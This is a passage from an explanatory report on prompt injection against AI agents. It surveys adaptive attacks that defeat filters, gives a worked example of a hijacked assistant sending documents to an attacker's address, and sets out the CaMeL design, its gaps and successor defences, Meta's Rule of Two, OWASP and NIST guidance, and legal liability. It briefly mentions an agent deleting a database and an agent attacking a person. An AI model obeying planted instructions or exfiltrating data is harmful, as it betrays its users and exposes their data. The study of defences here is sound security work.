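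Victims may also not notice attacks. Google's search left out social media and could not cover private inboxes, where an attack like EchoLeak would arrive. It could find only wording that resembled known injections. Finding a planted instruction on a page also doesn't show whether any agent followed it. The agent's owner may see nothing either, because the agent's replies can look normal, as they usually did in Lan and colleagues' experiment. A company that later finds its customer list for sale might blame a stolen password and never check an email its agent read months before.

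Some victims probably know they were attacked and have said nothing. Even when the GDPR requires a company to report a breach, the company doesn't have to publish how the thief got in.

Low use is probably the main reason no large theft of money has come to light, because people usually notice quickly when money is missing. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of confirmed data thefts, because stolen data can go unnoticed for years. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by recording what text an agent had read before each tool call. Without that record, most investigators would have only a list of actions the agent was allowed to take.

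## CaMeL: limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even the most resistant models in Gray Swan's contests sometimes followed an attacker's instructions, and attackers can usually try again. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, is built on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes hijack a model, and it limits what the model can do when that happens. It makes agents slower and less useful, so the case for it depends on how well defences with smaller drawbacks work.

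### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers defend against injections by training models to resist them, warning models about them, and filtering out text that looks like one. These defences often seem nearly perfect in their inventors' tests, which mostly use a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks designed to beat them. A program wrote an attack, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. The researchers, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to beat defences.

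Two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks. These are the results for eight of the ten that target prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks which text to trust, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters out text that looks like an injection | Over 90% |
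| PIGuard | Filters in the same way | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

With a fixed list of attacks, the rate had been as low as 1 percent for the defences in the first row and 2 percent for MetaSecAlign. The attackers beat the remaining two, StruQ and Data Sentinel, in every case they tried. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every case.

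The attacking program had help that a criminal would not have, such as a filter's score for how suspicious each attempt looked. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) told their program only whether an attack had worked, and gave it six rounds to improve the attack. It still beat several filters. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28 percent of the adaptive ones.

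Filters did worst when the user left most decisions to the agent. PIGuard let through 54 percent of attacks when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said, and 17 percent when the request specified every detail. If someone tells an agent to work through a to-do list, an attacker can add an item that looks like all the others.

There is still a good case for training and filtering, which are cheap and lower the rate of successful attacks. In the same tests, 1.8 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, compared with 52 percent against the older GPT-4o-mini. A simple reminder of the user's request cut the rate on GPT-5.4-mini from 8.7 to 2.1 percent, and the agent finished as many ordinary tasks as before. The filters disrupted ordinary tasks more. PIGuard reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini finished from 67 to 44 percent, because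 it also removed harmless text the agent needed.

Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited" and note that they stop unsophisticated attackers. Willison is harsher and considers catching 95 percent of attacks a failing grade in security. Both views are reasonable because they concern different attackers. A filter that catches 95 percent of attacks will block most of a crude mass mailing, but it only delays an attacker who targets one company and keeps rewording the email.

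### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the results of the last one, so one hostile text can change every later step. In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits the agent into one model that plans and another that reads. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on this pattern.

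A planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan at once, as a short program in a restricted version of Python. Its input describes what the tools do but never includes what they return.

When a step needs information from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the program calls a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. This model must answer in a format the program specifies, for example a single email address. The program stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.

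An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against policies, such as a rule that emails may go only to trusted recipients. If the call breaks a policy, the interpreter refuses it or asks the user whether to allow it.

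CaMeL is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". A capability is the kind of ticket that Hardy wanted for his compiler in 1988. As in Hardy's scheme, the limits do not depend on the deputy's good judgement.

### A hostile meeting note

Suppose a manager, Priya, tells her assistant to send Bob the document he asked for at their last meeting. She adds that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. A consultant who attended the meeting wants to steal from the company, and he can edit the notes.

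Before the notes are opened, the planning model writes five steps: find the notes, get the document's name from them, get Bob's address from them, fetch the document, and email it to that address.

If the consultant writes an order to forward him the payroll files, an ordinary agent might obey it. In CaMeL, the order reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools, and the program has no step that sends payroll files.

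The consultant might instead write in the notes that Bob has a new email address, and give his own address. The quarantined model would return this valid address, and in the Dual LLM pattern the program would then send him the document. DeepMind's researchers pointed out this flaw and designed CaMeL's tags to address it. The tag shows that the address came from notes the consultant could edit. If the policy trusts only addresses in the company directory, the interpreter stops and asks Priya.

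But Priya would get the same question if Bob really had a new address and had put it in the notes himself. The tag records where the address came from, not whether it is correct, so CaMeL leaves the decision to her, and she may be too busy to check it.

The consultant could also change the document's name so that Bob gets a confidential price list instead of the agenda. If Bob is allowed to read the price list, every check passes.

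### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is the standard test for such defences. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, count 97 everyday tasks in it, covering office work, Slack messages, banking and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by hiding text in what the tools return. Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on all of these areas except office work:

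| Model | Tasks finished without CaMeL | Tasks finished with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

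CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but agents using it failed at between a third and three-fifths of the tasks they could otherwise finish. It looks like a poor choice for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose usefulness fell by 30 percentage points to prevent attacks that seldom worked anyway. The argument for CaMeL is that it should also protect against attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas testing a model can't show that it would resist them.

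Ma also led the design of a rival defence, but other researchers got similar results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but finished only 29 of the 97 tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax-M2.7, usually wrote a program that gathered the right information but stopped before doing what the user wanted. Some of CaMeL's security in these tests therefore came from agents doing very little.

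The policies also reduce the number of tasks an agent finishes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With the policies off, the models finished 67 and 71 percent of the tasks, and a handful of attacks succeeded. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any completed run, but each model finished only 37.5 percent of the tasks. The fixed plan provided most of the protection, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of a task and an attack, the attacker needed a step that a sensible plan for the task would never contain.

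CaMeL is also slow. According to *AttriGuard* (2026), it takes at least ten times as long as an undefended agent.

Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the scores of five models by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but those of the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, by only 13.4. One of CaMeL's designers worked on this study. The researchers tested CaMeL with its policies turned off, so the results probably understate how much performance a cautious company would lose.

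### What CaMeL does not prevent

CaMeL is meant to guarantee that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan and that no value reaches a tool against the policies. Both guarantees depend on an interpreter that tracks every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in that tracking. For example, a program might start with a note saying "rich", change it to "not rich" if a customer's balance is low, and send an email if the note still says "rich". CaMeL marks the note as secret only if the line that changes it runs. For a rich customer that line never runs, so the email goes out and reveals that the balance is high. This weakens CaMeL's guarantees, although an attacker would have trouble getting the planning model to write such a program.

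The fixed plan also protects less when the request is open-ended. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In two runs without policies, the planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file could again control the agent.

Corrupted content can pass through a sound plan. A hostile review can still distort a summary, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a reply drafted by the quarantined model could carry sensitive data or another injection aimed at the user's colleagues. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL trusts the user's first message completely. This is a problem if the user has pasted in text written by a stranger.

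Someone also has to write and update the policies. Willison says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous", because he has trouble with them himself after two decades in the field. Strict policies produce so many approval requests that users start to accept them all, while the tags provide little protection if the policies are loose.

### Successors in 2026

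Companies increasingly have one agent hand work to others, and CaMeL's protection can fail at these handoffs. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants and another sent messages, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinating agent included text from the database in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an injection in the database got it to email the applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and lets only the instructions reach a planning model. No attack in their tests succeeded against it, and its performance penalty was on average 3.2 percentage points larger than ordinary CaMeL's.

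Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planning model can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write plans that covered every situation it could foresee. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four in AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading undefended ones. An attacker can't add a branch but can influence which one the agent takes. In one demonstration, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice sent the agent to a hostile site. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) lets the planning model see the screen with the untrusted parts masked.

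Other researchers have dropped the fixed plan. In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a model reads only the user's request and decides which sources may supply each risky input to a tool. For example, if the user asks the agent to answer Lily's email, the address may come from a message that the mail system has confirmed is from Lily. The agent then works in an ordinary loop, and a program checks each risky input before the tool runs.

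ROPE works much better than CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, where CaMeL finished none. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE finished 36.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 46.7 percent for an undefended agent, and let through 0.3 percent of attacks. ROPE was less secure than CaMeL on AgentDojo, where 4.4 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded against ROPE with the same model.

ROPE's mistakes show how hard it is to tell a good value from a bad one by its origin. It blocked payment of a real electricity bill because the account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have forged. It also let an agent send a phishing link to a colleague because the user had named the colleague and ROPE did not check the message text.

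Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs that its tracking has no gaps of the kind they found in CaMeL. Their banking agent finished about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both successful attacks replaced a payment instruction in a file that the user had told the agent to obey. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports usefulness similar to CaMeL's without splitting the agent in two.

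### The Rule of Two, human approval and narrow credentials

Few companies will rebuild their agents around an interpreter soon, so simpler limits matter more for now. In October 2025 Meta proposed the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should do no more than two of three things in any one session: read untrusted input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside world. If a job requires all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should approve its actions.

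The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but also covers agents that delete or alter things. A manager can apply it in an afternoon without knowing how models work. It is still a rough guide, because an agent can satisfy it and still do harm. PocketOS's agent read nothing hostile, so it had only two of the three properties when it deleted the database. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, also had only two, because it both read strangers' comments and published articles but had no access to its operator's private data.

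Human approval works best for a few serious actions. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that checks an agent's permissions before each action and asks for confirmation before irreversible ones, such as deleting or publishing. The paper claims no formal guarantee. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, argues that a hijacked agent may move too fast for any person to interrupt it, and recommends automatic monitoring that can cut off its access. He is right about attacks spread over thousands of small actions, but a single bank transfer can wait for a person to approve it.

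Priya can't judge a bare request to approve sending a document to an unfamiliar address. She could judge it much better if the program showed her that the address came from notes the consultant had edited that morning, and CaMeL's tags would let a program show this.

Narrow credentials need no new research and add no computing time. If Priya's assistant can share documents only with colleagues, it can't send them to the consultant's address, whatever instructions the notes contain. If it can open only her project's folder, nobody can use it to get the payroll files. The consultant could still trick it into sending the wrong project document to the wrong colleague, but that is a much smaller loss.

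### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI both doubt that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. OpenAI said so in December 2025, comparing the problem to scams and social engineering.

They differ more over what to do. In his article for the Centre, David C mainly advised restricting what a confused model can reach. OpenAI also recommends limits, but has put a lot of work into making the model itself harder to hijack. It trained an automated attacker to find injections that worked on its Atlas browser, then trained the browser's agent to resist them. It also advised users to give specific instructions rather than telling an agent to read their email and do whatever is needed, which fits the AutoDojo results on loose requests.

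Neither view conflicts with CaMeL, whose quarantined model is as easy to fool as any other.

### What OWASP and NIST ask, and how a court might use it

Two American bodies publish the guidance lawyers are most likely to cite. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat both sets of guidance mainly as sources of shared vocabulary and categories of defence, but both also contain practical advice.

OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. It advises deployers to give an application the least access it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, label outside content, filter inputs and outputs, and test the application as an attacker would. Under "excessive agency", a separate entry, it also advises them to remove tools the agent doesn't need and to have the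 systems behind the remaining tools, not the model, check whether each request is allowed. A later OWASP list covers agents specifically.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a guide to attacks on AI in March 2025. It says current defences don't give full protection, and suggests that designers assume injections are possible. One of its suggestions is to use several models with different permissions, which is the idea behind CaMeL.

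Neither document is law, but courts can use such guidance to judge what a careful company would have known and done. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel company that hackers had broken into three times argued that it had no fair notice of what security the law required. A US appeals court said the Federal Trade Commission's nonbinding guidebook could have helped the company see that its security might be inadequate.

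Guidance can also protect a company that follows it. Hengesbaugh suggests that AI legislation could help deployers, because a deployer that met the legal standard could argue that it had taken due care. Ohio has had a law like this for ordinary data breaches since 2018. It gives a business a defence to some claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity.

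Suppose an accounting firm's email agent follows a hidden instruction and sends 300 clients' tax returns to a stranger. In a negligence case, the clients' lawyer would compare the agent's settings with OWASP's list. The agent could open every client's folder, email any address and send attachments without anyone's approval. The firm would reply that the list is voluntary, that it had bought a resistant model and a good filter, and that OWASP itself doubts that foolproof prevention exists.

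That explains why the model was fooled, but not why an agent answering one client could open the other 299 folders. A court would be much more likely to hold that the firm should have limited the agent to one client's folder at a time, which would have been a very small burden, than that it should have used CaMeL. The clients could point to NIST's suggestion about separate models, but the firm could show that CaMeL might have prevented the agent from doing half of its useful work.
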